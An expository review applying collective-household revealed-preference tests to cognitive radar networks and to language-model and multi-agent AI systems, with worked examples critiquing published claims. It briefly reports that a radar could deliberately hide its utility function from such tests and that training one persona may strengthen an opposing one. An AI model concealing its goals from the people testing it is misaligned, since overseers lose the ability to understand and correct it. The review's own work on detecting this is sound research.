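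Nobody observes the children's welfare or its price, so the test must find values for both. Each parent's choices must satisfy GARP when children's welfare is one of the public goods. The parents' use of time and money must also satisfy a condition like the one for a firm that maximises profit. At the price they jointly put on their children's welfare, no other combination of childcare and spending could have given them more value above its cost. An hour of childcare costs the parent's hourly wage, because the parent could have worked instead.

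Earlier studies usually assumed constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. Gauthier shows that data on the same households over several years can put limits on this relationship without that assumption, if returns are decreasing. He uses Aguiar and Kashaev's method to allow for measurement error and solves the computing problem that had led them to test only part of the collective model. His algorithm fixes some of the unknowns and draws possible values for the rest from a region defined by linear inequalities. It then fixes those values, draws the others, and repeats.

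With Dutch data on couples with children, Gauthier estimates that doubling all the inputs to children's welfare raises it by about 35% on average, compared with the 100% that constant returns would imply. The time of more educated mothers has about 6% more effect. For parents who don't own their home, an hour of childcare has about 7% less effect if the mother provides it and 11% less if the father does.

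Gauthier assumes efficiency throughout, so these results are not evidence against it. They show that a collective model with the same home production in every household may fail for reasons unrelated to how the couple decide. Passing the test is also less informative when an economist can choose the value of children's welfare and the parents' productivity in each year, because more records will then fit the model.

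## Detecting coordination in simulated radar networks (2022–2024)

Prices change little between household surveys, and nobody records who consumed what. Engineers studying machines can sometimes avoid both problems by varying the prices at will and measuring what each part of a machine uses. Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler (2022) appear to have been the first to try applying the collective test to machines, in *Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network*. They asked how an aircraft or drone could find out whether the radars tracking it share their power efficiently.

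These radars are cognitive, meaning they adjust their signals to the target they track. In *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2019) had already used Afriat's theorem to test whether a single radar chooses its signals as if it maximised a utility function. Engineers call this kind of problem inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a system's goals from its behaviour. Earlier methods for several agents assumed some structure, such as coordination, whereas the collective model lets the target test for it.

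### Manoeuvres as prices

| Household | Radar network |
|---|---|
| Member | Radar |
| Price of a good | How erratically the target moves in one dimension |
| Quantity of a good | Signal power that a radar devotes to that dimension |
| Total purchases | Total power, which the target measures with a receiver open to all directions |
| Assignable quantity | The part of one radar's power that a narrow-beam receiver picks up |
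| Budget | The network's power limit |

Snow and colleagues model a network of three radars as if it solved

> maximise μ¹U¹(q¹) + μ²U²(q²) + μ³U³(q³), subject to p·(q¹ + q² + q³) ≤ C,

where qⁱ is radar i's signal, p describes the target's manoeuvre and C is the power limit. If p is (0.5, 1) and C is 1, the network can emit 2 units in the first dimension, 1 unit in the second, or a mixture. The weights may differ between observations, as they may for a couple.

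Each radar's utility depends only on its own signal, so every signal counts as private consumption. The target can therefore use the mixed-integer programme for private goods, with three members instead of two. This is a strong assumption, because if the radars pooled their measurements, a precise measurement by one would benefit them all, as heating does in a household.

### The simulation

Snow and colleagues simulated ten observations of two-dimensional signals. They drew each price at random between 0.1 and 1.1 and gave the three radars fixed weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The target knew the total signal and a random share, between 10% and 100%, of each radar's true signal. The programme found a division of the total that was consistent with three utility maximisers, and Afriat's formula then gave a utility function for each radar. Other divisions and utility functions might have fitted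 the same signals.

Efficient choices always satisfy the test, so the programme was bound to accept these data. The result is more a check of the code than of the method.

The accepted data may also have involved little sharing of the budget. The three utility functions were q₁q₂, q₁ + q₂ and √q₁ × q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are a radar's own signals in the two dimensions. Doubling a radar's budget multiplies its maximum utility by 4, 2 and about 2.8 respectively. None of the radars has diminishing returns, so the weighted sum of their utilities is highest when one radar gets the whole budget. At these weights that is the second radar, unless both prices are below about 0.26, as in fewer than 3% of observations. So either one radar emitted nearly everything or the simulation settled on a suboptimal division.

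For comparison, Snow and colleagues generated 100 data sets in which each radar emitted a random amount between 0 and 1 in each dimension, regardless of what the target did. The programme accepted 5 of them.

### Readings on individual radars

These rejections could not have come from totals alone, because rejecting a group of three from totals requires at least four goods, and these signals had two dimensions.

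An example shows how the readings help. Suppose the target can attribute a signal of at least (1, 3) to one radar at prices (1, 2), and at least (3, 1) at prices (2, 1). Suppose also that, given the target's readings of the other radars, this radar could have emitted at most 0.2 more in either dimension.

In the first observation, the radar's signal cost at least 7, while its second signal would have cost at most 3.2 + 2 × 1.2 = 5.6. In the second observation, the same costs apply with the two signals swapped. The radar's choices are therefore inconsistent however the target divides the remainder. If the readings left 1 unit unattributed in each dimension, the radar could have emitted (1, 3) and then (4, 2). The second signal would then have cost 8 in the first observation, more than the 7 the first signal cost, so the choices would be consistent.

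The test rejected random networks far more often than the general test could have rejected random records for the Russian couples. Economists knew only the couples' total purchases. The simulation also had far larger price changes and two more observations, so the radar readings don't account for the whole difference.

### Radars that act alone

Random emissions are easy to reject, but three radars that never communicate, each with its own power supply and utility function, would pass the test. Their signals are like the purchases of a couple who spend separate incomes on private goods, which also pass. Three radars that always emitted the same signals, whatever the target did, would pass as well, because no signal would ever use less of the budget than another.

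Passing therefore shows that each radar could be using its power consistently, but not that the radars coordinate. Evidence of a shared budget would have to come from another pattern, such as the total cost of the signals staying at a fixed limit while the cost of each radar's signal rose and fell. The radars would then be unlikely to have separate fixed budgets.

### Noisy signals

Snow and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Statistical Detection of Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network*, assume that the target measures every radar's full signal, but with errors. An exact test might then reject an efficient network because of one bad measurement. They therefore add some slack, Φ, to each radar's Afriat inequalities:

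> uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ [pₜ·(qₛ − qₜ) + Φ].

For each radar, the test computes the smallest Φ for which the radar's inequalities have a solution. The test statistic is the largest of these values. Suppose one radar, like the two-good household, emits (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1). Each time, the other signal would have cost 2 less, so the radar's Φ is 2.

The target must then judge whether measurement errors could explain a statistic of that size. Let εₜ be the error in a radar's measured signal in observation t, and let Ψ be the largest value of pₜ·(εₜ − εₛ) over all radars and pairs of observations. Ψ is the most that the errors can shift any comparison toward a violation. If the true signals satisfy the inequalities without slack, the measured signals satisfy them with a slack of Ψ, so an efficient network's statistic cannot exceed Ψ.

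The target doesn't know the actual errors, but if it knows their distribution, it can simulate many sets of them and count how often Ψ exceeds the observed statistic. It rejects coordination if this proportion is below a threshold γ, such as 5%. For the radar above, it would reject coordination if Ψ exceeded 2 in 3% of the simulations.

With this rule, the probability of wrongly rejecting an efficient network, and so overlooking coordination, is at most γ, provided the target assumes the right distribution of errors. The rule does not limit the risk of finding coordination where there is none, because errors can hide a violation as well as create one. If the target measured the radar's second signal as (7, 2) instead of (4, 2), that signal would appear to have cost 11 in the first observation, more than the 10 the radar spent, and the contradiction would disappear. Snow and Krishnamurthy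 also claim that a network must be coordinating if every radar's Φ is within its error bound, but this example shows that the claim is false.

In Snow and Krishnamurthy's simulations, Ψ consistently exceeded the statistic in a higher proportion of runs for coordinated radars than for radars that emitted at random. But the proportion for coordinated radars fell to zero as measurement errors became very small, so a target with almost perfect measurements would reject coordination even when it was present. This contradicts the guarantee. They call the result somewhat counterintuitive and leave it for further study. A possible explanation is that the simulated signals were not exactly efficient. Small numerical mistakes in computing them would matter little when measurement errors were large, but would exceed Ψ when measurement errors were tiny.

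### Weights that have to vary

The 2023 study also changes the definition of coordination. Its main theorem states that the network maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with the same weights in every observation, if and only if each radar's signals satisfy the Afriat inequalities separately. Efficient choices with fixed weights do satisfy the inequalities, but the converse is false.

The two-good household from the first section is a counterexample. Suppose two radars emit the same totals at the same prices, with radar A emitting 40% of the total the first time and 60% the second. Ann's and Bob's choices were each consistent with these shares, so the radars' choices are too, and the separate inequalities have a solution. With fixed weights, however, the network would have a single utility function for its total signal, and the totals violate GARP. The weights must therefore vary, with radar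 B's weight relative to A's falling to less than a twelfth of its earlier value.

Snow and Krishnamurthy cite the 2022 study for the proof, but that study correctly allowed the weights in the inequalities to vary. To test for fixed weights, the target could require λₜ to be the same for every radar in each observation, after rescaling their utility functions. This would still be a linear programme. In the example, adding the four inequalities would then give 0 ≤ −2λ₁ − 2λ₂, which is impossible for positive λ₁ and λ₂. The stricter test would also reject some networks whose radars act alone, all of which the published test accepts.

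### From noisy signals to utility functions

Snow and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Multi-Agent Coordinated Sensing*, repeat the theorem with fixed weights and then study how to recover the radars' utility functions from noisy signals. The simplest method is to choose the numbers that come closest to satisfying the inequalities, but a few bad measurements can then produce utility functions far from the true ones. They instead consider all probability distributions of signals within a certain distance of the measured data, and choose the numbers that need the least slack on average under the worst of these distributions.

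In 100 simulations of three radars with five observations each, the robust method reduced the worst-case error from 0.90 to 0.46 but slightly raised the average error, from 0.063 to 0.069. The error is the distance between the efficient signals implied by the recovered functions and the true ones.

All these results come from signals that the researchers simulated with the price-like budget constraint built in, so they cannot show whether real radars face one. The simulations also assume that the target knows the number of radars and that the radars' objectives stay the same while it manoeuvres. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, discusses how a radar could deliberately hide its utility function from such tests, in which case failing a test would not rule out coordination. He plans to extend the methods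 to groups of drones.

### Changing the rules until the test passes

Snow and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design using Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences*, use the test to choose the rules of a game. In mechanism design, a designer sets rules that lead self-interested people or machines to a good outcome for the group, and usually has to know their utility functions. In their paper, the designer only observes what the players do under different constraints, and assumes that they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own action.

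The theorem replaces the shared linear budget with a separate limit for each player, which may be nonlinear. If gₜ(a) is the amount by which an action a exceeds a player's limit in observation t, and aₛ is the player's action in observation s, the inequalities become

> uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ gₜ(aₛ).

The smallest slack that makes all the players' inequalities solvable measures how far the rules are from passing. An algorithm tries two slightly different sets of rules, compares their slacks, moves towards the better set with some added randomness, and repeats.

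Snow and Krishnamurthy simulated three firms that pollute a river. A local authority controlled seven numbers that affected the firms' costs and prices. For each set of rules, it observed the firms under ten sets of pollution limits. The slack reached zero at the 59th step. The simulated limits applied to the firms' combined pollution, but in the theorem each player has a separate limit.

Zero slack means that the observed actions maximise the players' total utility for some set of utility functions. The theorem's proof constructs a utility function for each player that depends only on that player's own action, so no player's action affects another's utility. In the river game, each firm's output lowers the others' revenue, so the firms' actual total profit could still be below its maximum when the slack reaches zero and the algorithm stops.

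## Applying the tests to AI systems made of several parts (2025–2026)

An experimenter can give a language model, a program that generates text, thousands of budgets in a day and choose every price, whereas a survey may record a household's purchases once a year. Researchers have run revealed-preference tests on language models since 2023, nearly always treating the model as one decision maker. Nobody appears to have published a test of the collective model, with prices, several members and efficient choices, on a language model. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) measures "collective rationality", but uses the term for how well copies of a model cooperate in games and how accurately they answer questions as a group.

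In this literature, "preference" usually means a pattern in choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), for example, uses the word descriptively and takes no position on whether models have experiences.

### Language models as single decision makers

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using Afriat's theorem to evaluate language models, because the tester needs only the model's own choices and no correct answers. The tester gives the model a role, a list of prices and an income, and asks it to divide the income among goods. Andrews reviews earlier experiments and reports no new ones. In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in decisions about risk, time, sharing and food. They scored the choices with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). For a given fraction e, a chosen bundle counts as revealed preferred to another only if the other would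 have cost at most e times what the buyer spent. The CCEI is the largest e for which the choices satisfy GARP. The two-good household from the first section scores 0.8, because each time it spent 10 when the bundle it chose the other time would have cost 8. GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 in all four kinds of decision, better than people in comparable experiments.

Chen and colleagues used only two goods and fairly few budgets, which makes a high score easier to get. Their data also cannot show whether several decision makers made the choices, because rejecting the collective model even for two decision makers requires at least three goods.

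Andrews advises testers to keep the model's role fixed within each batch of questions. He cites a 2025 study by Wen, who found that giving a model an expert persona, such as a biotechnology expert or an economist, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. But if a model answers the same budget problem differently when the tester rewords it, Andrews counts the inconsistency against the model. This makes sense for someone who wants a dependable adviser, but a tester who wants to count decision makers has to keep the wording fixed too. Otherwise, a model that reacts to wording will look like two decision makers with different preferences.

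Buchanan and Foster (2026) measured several such reactions in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They asked twelve models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to choose between investment portfolios described by expected return and risk. Each model had to answer with a single token, such as A or B, without reasoning first. The table shows the range of scores across the models.

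| Property | What a score of 1 requires | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Always answering with one of the labels | 0.758–1.000 |
| Monotonicity | Favouring a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Passing through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | No cycles among three portfolios | 0.857–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Choosing A and B equally often when both are the same portfolio | 0.000–0.836 |
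| Independence | Keeping the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third joins the menu | 0.122–0.920 |

The models ranked portfolios fairly consistently, but the strength of their preferences depended on things that should not matter, including wording. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3, two other phrasings raised the independence score from 0.32 to 0.45 and 0.48, while transitivity stayed between 0.97 and 1.00. For the 8-billion-parameter version, transitivity ranged from 0.90 to 0.96.

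These portfolios had no prices and the models had no budget, so the study tests whether choices fit a ranking, not whether they satisfy GARP. The transitivity scores also come from averages. Buchanan and Foster presented each pair twice, swapping the labels the second time, and combined the two results to remove the models' bias towards a particular label.

### One ranking or several

Averaging a model's answers can produce a consistent ranking that none of the separate sets of answers follows. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found this in five models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini and Grok. They asked each model which of two acts was worse, where the acts violated different moral principles, such as loyalty and physical care. Six sets of stories and two orders of presentation gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.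 They read the probability of each answer directly from the model's first token.

In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the seven principles matched the model's more likely answer on every pair. The model followed the ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 8 sets.

Wasson and colleagues also asked whether a mixture of rankings could explain the answers, as if the model drew a ranking at random each time and used it to answer. Any ranking of three options agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so under a mixture the probabilities of these three answers add up to at most 2. A model that gave each of them 80% of the time would exceed this limit. Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture.

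Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking or the violations of it in 26 of 30 comparisons. But when the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averages matched none of the 12 sets. Buchanan and Foster's transitivity scores may therefore overstate how consistent a model is under any one presentation.

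Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, come closest to a test for several decision makers. They asked seven models to compare jokes, people whom a runaway car might hit, the populations of American cities, and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model has one ranking and its inconsistencies are independent noise, then when it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models violated this condition by more than chance could explain, even with the wording and order fixed.

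Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with several rankings, each with a fixed probability of being drawn. For each answer, the model draws one ranking and follows it with some noise. This is a random version of situation-dependent dictatorship, in which one member decides alone on each occasion. The model often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was 4.9 for one DeepSeek model and 1.0 for Google's Gemma 4.

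These numbers are weak evidence of rival values inside a model. For one small model, OLMo 3, the effective number was also 4.9 when it compared city populations. That task has a correct answer, so several rankings can only mean several kinds of mistake. Chawla and colleagues also mention that cycles can arise without several rankings, either from comparing options on more than one criterion or from noise that is correlated between options. A mixture may also predict better than one ranking and still be wrong. Any mixture of Chawla and colleagues' kind would meet the whole condition that 47 of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets failed, including the limit of 2 for the three probabilities, although the two studies used different questions.

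Neither study can show whether a group is efficient, because neither includes prices or budgets and the deciders in a mixture take turns without compromising.

### A theory of sub-agents

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, developed a theory of parts that do compromise. They define an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as possible next tokens. Its utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, because developers train language models to maximise the log-probability of text. Sub-agents with distributions P₁ to Pₙ and weights β₁ to βₙ, which add up to 1, form a group whose distribution P satisfies

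> log P(o) = β₁ log P₁(o) + … + βₙ log Pₙ(o) + a constant,

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weighted sum resembles the one a collective household maximises, but there is no budget. A sub-agent benefits from joining if its expected utility is at least as high under the group's distribution as under its own.

With only two outcomes, the sub-agents can't both gain. Suppose one gives the first outcome a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.9. Both would like that outcome to be as likely as possible. With equal weights, the group gives it about 0.79, so the first sub-agent gains and the second loses. If they favour different outcomes, the group's probability falls between theirs, and both like it less than their own.

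With three outcomes, both sub-agents can gain. Suppose one has the probabilities (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) and the other has (0.90, 0.03, 0.07). With equal weights, the group's probabilities are about (0.908, 0.046, 0.046), and each sub-agent's expected utility rises from −0.386 to −0.381. Because the sub-agents disagree about the unlikely outcomes, the group makes the outcome they both favour slightly more likely. Lee and colleagues also prove that for some sets of sub-agents, no choice of weights lets all of them gain, and that sub-agents can never all gain if the group averages their probabilities. Averaging is equivalent to choosing a dictator at random, as in the mixture of rankings.

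The theory provides no test on choices, because Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution can be split into any number of different sub-agents. Suppose a model chooses A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. With equal weights, it could consist of one sub-agent with probabilities 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 and another that is indifferent between all three. It could also consist of one with probabilities 8/9, 1/18 and 1/18 and another with probabilities 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9. Both pairs produce the same choice probabilities, so we can't tell from the model's choices how many sub-agents there are or what they want.

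Lee and colleagues also apply the theory to personas. If training strengthens a benevolent persona while the model's overall output has to stay close to what it was, and the other aligned personas keep their weights, then the weight on some opposing persona must rise. They present this as a result about the probability model and do not claim to have found such personas in a particular network.

### Weights that follow predictions

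Members can also disagree about facts. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell showed in 2017 that when a system acts for several people who disagree in this way, it must change over time how much weight it gives each person's preferences in order to be efficient.

Suppose an assistant has to plan how to divide 100 between Ann and Bob tomorrow. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 80%, and Bob thinks it is 20%. If they have equal weights and logarithmic utilities, the efficient plan gives Ann 80 and Bob 20 if it rains, and the reverse if it stays dry. Both prefer this plan to an equal split, because each thinks they will probably get the larger amount. If it rains, the assistant acts as if Ann's weight were four times Bob's.

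In general, the plan maximises wᴬEᴬ[Uᴬ] + wᴮEᴮ[Uᴮ], where each expectation uses that person's own beliefs. After an event o, the part of the plan that still matters has the weights

> wᴬ × Pᴬ(o) and wᴮ × Pᴮ(o),

so each weight is multiplied by the probability that the person gave to what happened. A principal whose predictions come true gains influence, much as the more patient partner in a couple does under a fixed plan.

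The collective test allows members' weights to change between observations, so news that changes only the weights would not make an efficient system fail. But news can also change what each member wants, as rain does when Ann and Bob are buying umbrellas. An experimenter should therefore present every budget in a fresh session with the same background information.

### Goods, prices and a budget

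*PACE* (2026) lists six resources that systems of language-model agents use: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent attempts at a task, and calls to outside tools. Some of these cannot serve as goods in a revealed-preference test, because total tokens include reasoning tokens, money is what the system pays with, and less time is better than more.

*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) offers a template for the prices. Each action has a cost in abstract units. A broad search costs several times as much as a simple local operation, handing work to a composite agent costs roughly ten times as much, and asking a person costs the most. An agent that exceeds the budget gets the worst possible score. The experimenter's software should enforce the budget, because agents may misjudge their spending. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that strong agents are not necessarily good at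 predicting how much of a budget they will need.

Resources for a single task would still be poor goods for this purpose. If all the parts want the right answer to one question, they are like a household that turns everything it buys into one final good. Such a household passes the test for a single buyer however many members it has. The goods should be things the parts could disagree about, such as computing time for different projects. Computing time is also divisible, so it avoids the misleading GARP violations that can arise with tool calls and other goods that come in whole units.

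An experiment needs at least four projects (the goods) and four lists of prices (the observations) to be able to rule out three decision makers.

### Four menus that could rule out three parts

Suppose a system has 53 credits to spend on computing time for four projects. On each of four menus, one project costs 10 credits an hour and the other three cost 1 credit an hour, with a different project being the expensive one each time. The system always buys five hours for the expensive project and one hour for each of the others, so it spends 50 + 3 = 53 credits.

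At the same prices, each of its other three bundles contains one hour for the expensive project, five for one of the cheap projects and one for each of the other two cheap ones. Each bundle would cost 10 + 5 + 2 = 17, and all three would cost 51.

Three members with stable tastes who choose efficiently cannot have made these choices, because each bundle cost more than the other three together at the prices when it was chosen. This pattern rules out any group with fewer members than observations. Four members could have made the choices if each cared about only one project and had the most influence when that project was expensive.

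The number of hours is crucial. The table shows what happens if the system buys a different number of hours for the expensive project, still buys one hour for each of the others, and gets just enough credits to pay for them all.

| Hours for the dear project | Credits spent | Cost of one other bundle | Cost of two | Cost of three | Sizes of group ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 26 | 39 | None |
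| 2 | 23 | 14 | 28 | 42 | One |
| 3 | 33 | 15 | 30 | 45 | One and two |
| 4 | 43 | 16 | 32 | 48 | One and two |
| 5 | 53 | 17 | 34 | 51 | One, two and three |

A system that buys less of whatever is expensive will not produce this pattern. Suppose that on each menu it spends its 53 credits on one hour for the expensive project and 15, 14 and 14 hours for the others. On any other menu, the hours for the project that is expensive there would alone cost at least 140 credits. None of the system's bundles would be affordable on another menu, so the record satisfies GARP and fits any number of members. Most sensible systems will respond to prices in this way, whether they have one part or ten, so we learn very little from a pass.

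Letting the advocate of the most expensive project speak last in a discussion among four agents could produce the opposite pattern. An experimenter could build such a system and check whether the test detects the pattern.

### Repetition, mistakes and random choices

A language model may answer the same question differently each time. Buchanan and Foster generally asked each question 20 to 50 times, each time in a separate session, when they couldn't see a model's internal probabilities. An experimenter can do the same here, but should not average the answers before testing them.

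Suppose the system chooses independently on each menu and is equally likely to buy five hours for the expensive project and one for each of the others, or one hour for the expensive project and 15, 14 and 14 for the others. About one record in 16 will have the first kind of bundle on all four menus and rule out a three-member model. The average bundle has three hours for the expensive project and about 7.5 to 8 for each of the others. It would exceed the budget on every other menu, so the averages would satisfy GARP. It is better to test complete records, each with one answer per menu, and report how many fail than to test the averages.

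The margin in the example is also small. With a 5% tolerance for mistakes, the limit is 50.35 credits and the three other bundles cost 51, so the record no longer rules out three members, though it still rules out one and two. If the system bought six hours for the expensive project, it would spend 63 credits when the other three bundles cost 54, and the record would rule out three members at any tolerance up to about 14%.

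The experimenter also needs to know how often random choices would fail the tests. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with 100 simulated agents who each divide 25 budgets at random. For the four menus here, if every division of the 53 credits is equally likely, about 5% of random records violate GARP. Fewer than one in a trillion rule out three members, because the system would have to spend nearly everything on the expensive project in all four menus. The design shows that rejection is possible, but it has almost no power against random choices.

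More menus would help, particularly if their budgets overlap so that the system can often afford its earlier choices. Andrews suggests having a second model propose new problems based on the results so far. This would make violations easier to find, but the random baseline would have to use the same procedure. Andrews notes that the CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a bundle costs exactly as much as the budget. He proves that this almost never happens when the tester draws prices independently from continuous distributions, but prices chosen in response to earlier answers would not meet that condition.

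The experimenter can then test each record for one, two and three members, and compare the models by predictive success, because pass rates alone would always favour more members.

### Systems built from separate agents

Some AI systems consist of several language-model agents that exchange messages and share a budget. The experimenter knows how many agents there are and can read logs of what each one used. If one agent spent three hours of computing on its own project, that time is an assignable quantity in the mixed-integer programme for private goods. If the logs cover everything and all the goods are private, the experimenter only has to test each agent's own record. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) describes a test of this kind for agents whose separate allocations the observer can see. It makes the same mistake as the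 radar papers by claiming that passing the test implies fixed weights. A document that one agent retrieves and all of them can read is a public good, so the test needs personalised prices for it.

The experimenter can also run each agent alone at the same prices, as in the experiments where students chose first alone and then in pairs. The solo choices show what each agent prefers, so the experimenter can look for an affordable allocation that every agent would have preferred to the one the group chose. This assumes that agents have the same preferences alone as in the group. That may not hold for agents, just as it may not for people who move in together. The persona results suggest that just changing a model's role can change its choices.

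An experimenter can also change the balance of power. Giving one of two agents more turns in the discussion and letting it speak last might act as two distribution factors, enough for the proportionality test of efficiency. The instructions and budget must stay the same, and the extra turns must not change either agent's preferences.

An experimenter could check the method by giving the agents known preferences. Buchanan and Foster did this for single models by fine-tuning, or training a model further on chosen examples. They trained two versions of a small Llama model to have risk aversions of 0.0001 and 0.0045 on their scale, then estimated 0.000087 and 0.00456 from choices the models had not seen in training. If two such models shared a budget, the experimenter would know the group's size and preferences. A single model with the same software would be the control.

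### Other explanations for the results

A record of choices that fails the test for one member but passes the test for two may still come from a single agent with changing tastes or noisy answers. Using the same model and wording in fresh sessions prevents drift in its tastes, but not random variation. If a single control agent fails GARP about as often, the failures are no reason to think the other system has several parts. If the control fails much less often, several deciders are one possible explanation for the extra failures. Choices alone cannot distinguish an agent that switches between two sets of tastes from two agents who take turns, so the experimenter would have to look at logs or change how much say a part has.

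The parts may also fail to choose efficiently. In the experiments of *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), an agent can answer locally or make a query that benefits the group. When the agent's own share of the benefit is small enough, it does better for itself by answering locally. Five models compared these payoffs correctly at least 99.7% of the time, but two, Muse and Fable, still made the query more than half the time at every setting tested. One therefore can't infer a group's efficiency from whether its members understand the payoffs. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) shows that two agents who share a utility function may still not count as a single agent, depending on how each reasons about the other.

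A system of two agents could fail the test for two decision makers if the agents are inefficient, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that there is a third. When the agents are separate, the experimenter knows how many there are and can interpret the failure as evidence of inefficiency or unstable preferences. The test for couples who do not cooperate could help distinguish between these two explanations.

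An agent may also have no relevant preferences and follow a fixed rule. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), several models contributed the same amount to a group effort regardless of the risk of failure. Yet when the researchers asked about the options separately, the same models ranked them correctly and changed the ranking with the risk. On the four menus, a system that always gave each project the same number of hours would buy about four hours for each and satisfy GARP. The experimenter should therefore check whether choices respond to prices at all before interpreting a pass.

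A household gives something up when it buys one thing instead of another, but a model that divides imaginary credits may give up nothing. The experimenter can make the budget real by supplying the computing time the system buys and stopping work when the credits run out. The choices then affect the projects, whether or not those effects matter to the model. The theorems require only that the buyer chooses as if more is better, which the experimenter can check with menus where one option is better in every respect. All twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models passed such a check on hypothetical portfolios. Responding consistently to prices is harder. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) compares a model's judgements of items with its judgements of offers that pair an item with a price, and concludes that they do not fit a single utility function.

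### One trained network

When the system is a single trained network, its parts are hypothetical. They have no separate logs, and nobody can run one without the others. An experimenter could ask the network to play different personas, but these might not correspond to anything that influences its ordinary choices. If a record of choices ruled out models with one or two members, at least three sets of stable preferences would be needed to describe the choices as efficient. This would not show that the network contains three parts, because noise, a reaction to the wording or an inefficient process could produce the same record.

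Researchers might learn more by intervening inside the network. If they could strengthen or weaken something they believed to be one of two parts, the intervention would act as a distribution factor. If two such interventions only shifted the balance between the parts, they would have to change the hours bought for the four projects in the same proportions. If one moved time from the first project to the second and the other moved it from the third to the fourth, either the two-part description would be wrong or at least one intervention would have changed the parts' preferences as well as their weights.
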